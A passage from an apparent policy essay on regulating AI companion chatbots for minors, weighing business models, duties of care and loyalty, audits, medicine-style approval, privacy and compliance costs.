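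A duty to step in when a user becomes dependent is closer to fading than a list of banned features. But this duty applies only once something has gone wrong, whereas a fading companion would help a girl who relies on it without visible harm. A company can also easily evade a ban on certain design goals by saying that its goal is satisfaction and that any dependence is accidental. Assessing dependence also requires a company to monitor users' emotions, which some families would dislike even more than the companion itself.

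Companies may also respond to strict rules by withdrawing products, as the RedNote users found.

### Changing how companies earn money

Even if laws ban features designed to keep users hooked, a company could still lose half its income per user by helping teenagers move on. Some protections would therefore have to change what the company is paid for.

**Fixed-term products.** Parents could pay 100 dollars in advance for a companion that lasts one school year. The company would be paid the same whether their daughter wrote every night or lost interest by Christmas. This removes the reward for keeping her hooked during the year, but it doesn't require that she be more capable by the end of it. Once the parents have paid, every message also costs the company money, so it gains if the companion is dull enough to put her off. And in June it could offer a second year with the same character, when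 she is sad about losing it.

**Payment for outcomes.** A school or health insurer could pay part of the fee only if independent assessors found that a teenager was coping better without the companion than they had before using it. This is the only business arrangement discussed here that directly rewards greater unaided ability. The bonuses would have to be large. If the company received 40 dollars per user in advance and half its users succeeded, it would need a bonus of 320 dollars per success to average the 200 dollars per user that the ordinary companion brings in.

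The company could also look successful by recruiting teenagers who were about to improve anyway and turning away those with no friends. To prevent this, the school or insurer would have to assign users itself and compare them with similar teenagers who didn't use the companion. That assessment might cost more than the companion, and it could still be gamed, as any measure can.

**Nonprofit or public provision.** A charity or health service has no shareholders who want users to stay, and a health service might save money if teenagers needed less support. But nonprofits often have to show funders how many people they reach, and a high number of weekly users looks better in a grant application than a high number who have stopped. Public funding could also end suddenly, leaving users in the same position as the families who owned Moxie. Some teenagers would trust a public companion less, especially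 if they thought their school could read what they wrote.

**Staff pay.** A company could stop tying bonuses to the number of users or the time they spend with the companion. This would cost little and would remove one reason for a product manager to oppose making the companion less needed. However, many technology workers own shares in their employer, and those shares may rise in value when usage does. Changing the bonuses would not remove that incentive, and staff would still know which results pleased their managers.

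Of these options, a fixed term is the easiest to try, provided families can get a refund if the companion gets worse. Paying for outcomes fits the goal best but depends on measures nobody has yet tested for this purpose.

### Duties and outside audits

A duty of care would require companies to take precautions against harms to minors that they could reasonably foresee. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose one and to require safety evaluations with public results. It argues that companies can too easily abandon voluntary promises, citing a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

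A duty of care wouldn't require companions to become less needed, but it could cover behaviour that no list of banned features mentions. If a company's own data showed that a girl was losing sleep over her companion, the company would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Ambrose's objection that such a duty is too vague has some force, because healthy reliance and dependence can look alike in a company's records.

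Enforcement through the courts also comes late, and the threat of damages deters a company less if it may not survive long enough to pay them. Character.AI went bankrupt while facing claims that it had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to remain in use under licence, with Disney starting the bidding at 20 million dollars.

A duty of loyalty would target retention more directly. Bernstein cites a Virginia bill that would stop companies from putting engagement and retention metrics ahead of users' wellbeing, and a North Carolina bill that would prohibit them from fostering emotional dependence. Under the Virginia approach, a regulator could ask why a company kept the question about Maya after learning that it made users stay up later. A company could evade the rule by not collecting evidence about sleep or wellbeing, so the duty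 would have to require companies to look for that evidence.

Audits could check whether a company met such duties. California's SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits. An earlier version, as summarised by CalMatters, would make the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the audit reports as confidential. Parents therefore couldn't use them to compare companions, and a company with a poor result might suffer little embarrassment.

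These audits check compliance with the law, which doesn't require fading. But auditors could learn a lot about a company's priorities from existing documents that show which product tests it ran, what triggered its notifications, what it rewarded in training and how it calculated bonuses. If every test the company counted as a success had increased use, and none had measured how teenagers coped, its claim to be building independence would look doubtful. Reviewing these documents would be much quicker than following users for two years, although a company could keep its real priorities out of them.

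### Approval modelled on medicines

Bernstein proposes treating companions more like medicines. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product stays within safety guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Regulators would monitor it afterwards and could recall it. She argues that existing proposals to ban companions for minors work like recalls, because a company could bring back a redesigned product once it met safety standards.

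Her scheme is more demanding than a ban on particular hooks, since a company would have to show what happens to users' relationships. But it doesn't require companions to become less needed, and it wouldn't remove the incentive to keep users, since drug companies can earn plenty from medicines that people take for life.

Regulators could, however, borrow another rule from medicines law, which requires drug makers to show that their products are effective as well as safe. They could require evidence from any company that advertises a companion as helping children become independent. Even without a full approval system, this would stop companies from winning over cautious parents with an untested promise. A company could evade the rule by hinting at independence without promising it, as some food packaging hints at health.

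Bernstein sensibly proposes monitoring AI products for as long as people use them, because they change after approval. She also notes that companies could fix many faults with a remote update, as carmakers now do. But an update may also change a companion's personality overnight, so a recall should come with notice and human support, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

### Cost, privacy and less careful products

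Critics of regulation worry most about the cost of complying with many different rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Ambrose warns that differing state laws could burden companies without protecting children. Broad definitions can also cover products that nobody uses for companionship. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover homework tutors, language-learning apps and accessibility tools.

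Bernstein replies that monitoring need not be expensive, because companies already collect data on how people use their products. This is only partly convincing, because no one can tell from usage logs whether a girl is coping better. OpenAI could afford a trial like the one outlined earlier, but a small company probably couldn't. If regulators required one for every product, they might leave the market to the largest companies. It would be more sensible for public funders to pay for a few good trials and for companies to show that their products share the features that worked.

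Privacy is a harder problem, because a company must find out which users are minors before it can protect them. New York's law requires companies to offer more than one way of checking age, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also delete the information immediately afterwards in most cases. This is a fairly careful compromise, but it may still deter a teenager who doesn't want anyone to know he is looking for help.

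California's alerts to parents involve a similar trade-off. They could save the life of a child whose parents don't know she is in danger, but a boy who is afraid of his father may never mention self-harm to a chatbot again. Fading adds another risk, because a companion that tracks a teenager's progress builds up a record of her quarrels, setbacks and fears. A company that goes bankrupt may try to sell such records, so the law should require companies to delete them when a companion closes, after giving users a chance to save copies.

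The last objection is that young people will move to less careful products. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks they may do so even if large companies keep their promises, and Character.AI's chief executive made the same claim about his company's earlier restrictions. The group notes that chatbots that allow romantic or sexual role-play are popular with teenagers. This shows that less careful products have an audience, but not that safeguards drove anyone away.

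This objection is strongest when only one company tries to make its companion less needed. Its competitors can offer more reassurance and fewer questions, and its most reliant users have the most reason to switch. Rules that applied to every company would narrow the difference between products. For companies based abroad, Bernstein suggests requiring Apple and Google to remove rule-breaking apps from their US stores, and restricting payments, as the United States has done with online gambling.

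Neither measure would stop a determined 16-year-old from finding a free companion on a website. They would work better for an 11-year-old, who is more likely to use whatever her parents let her install.
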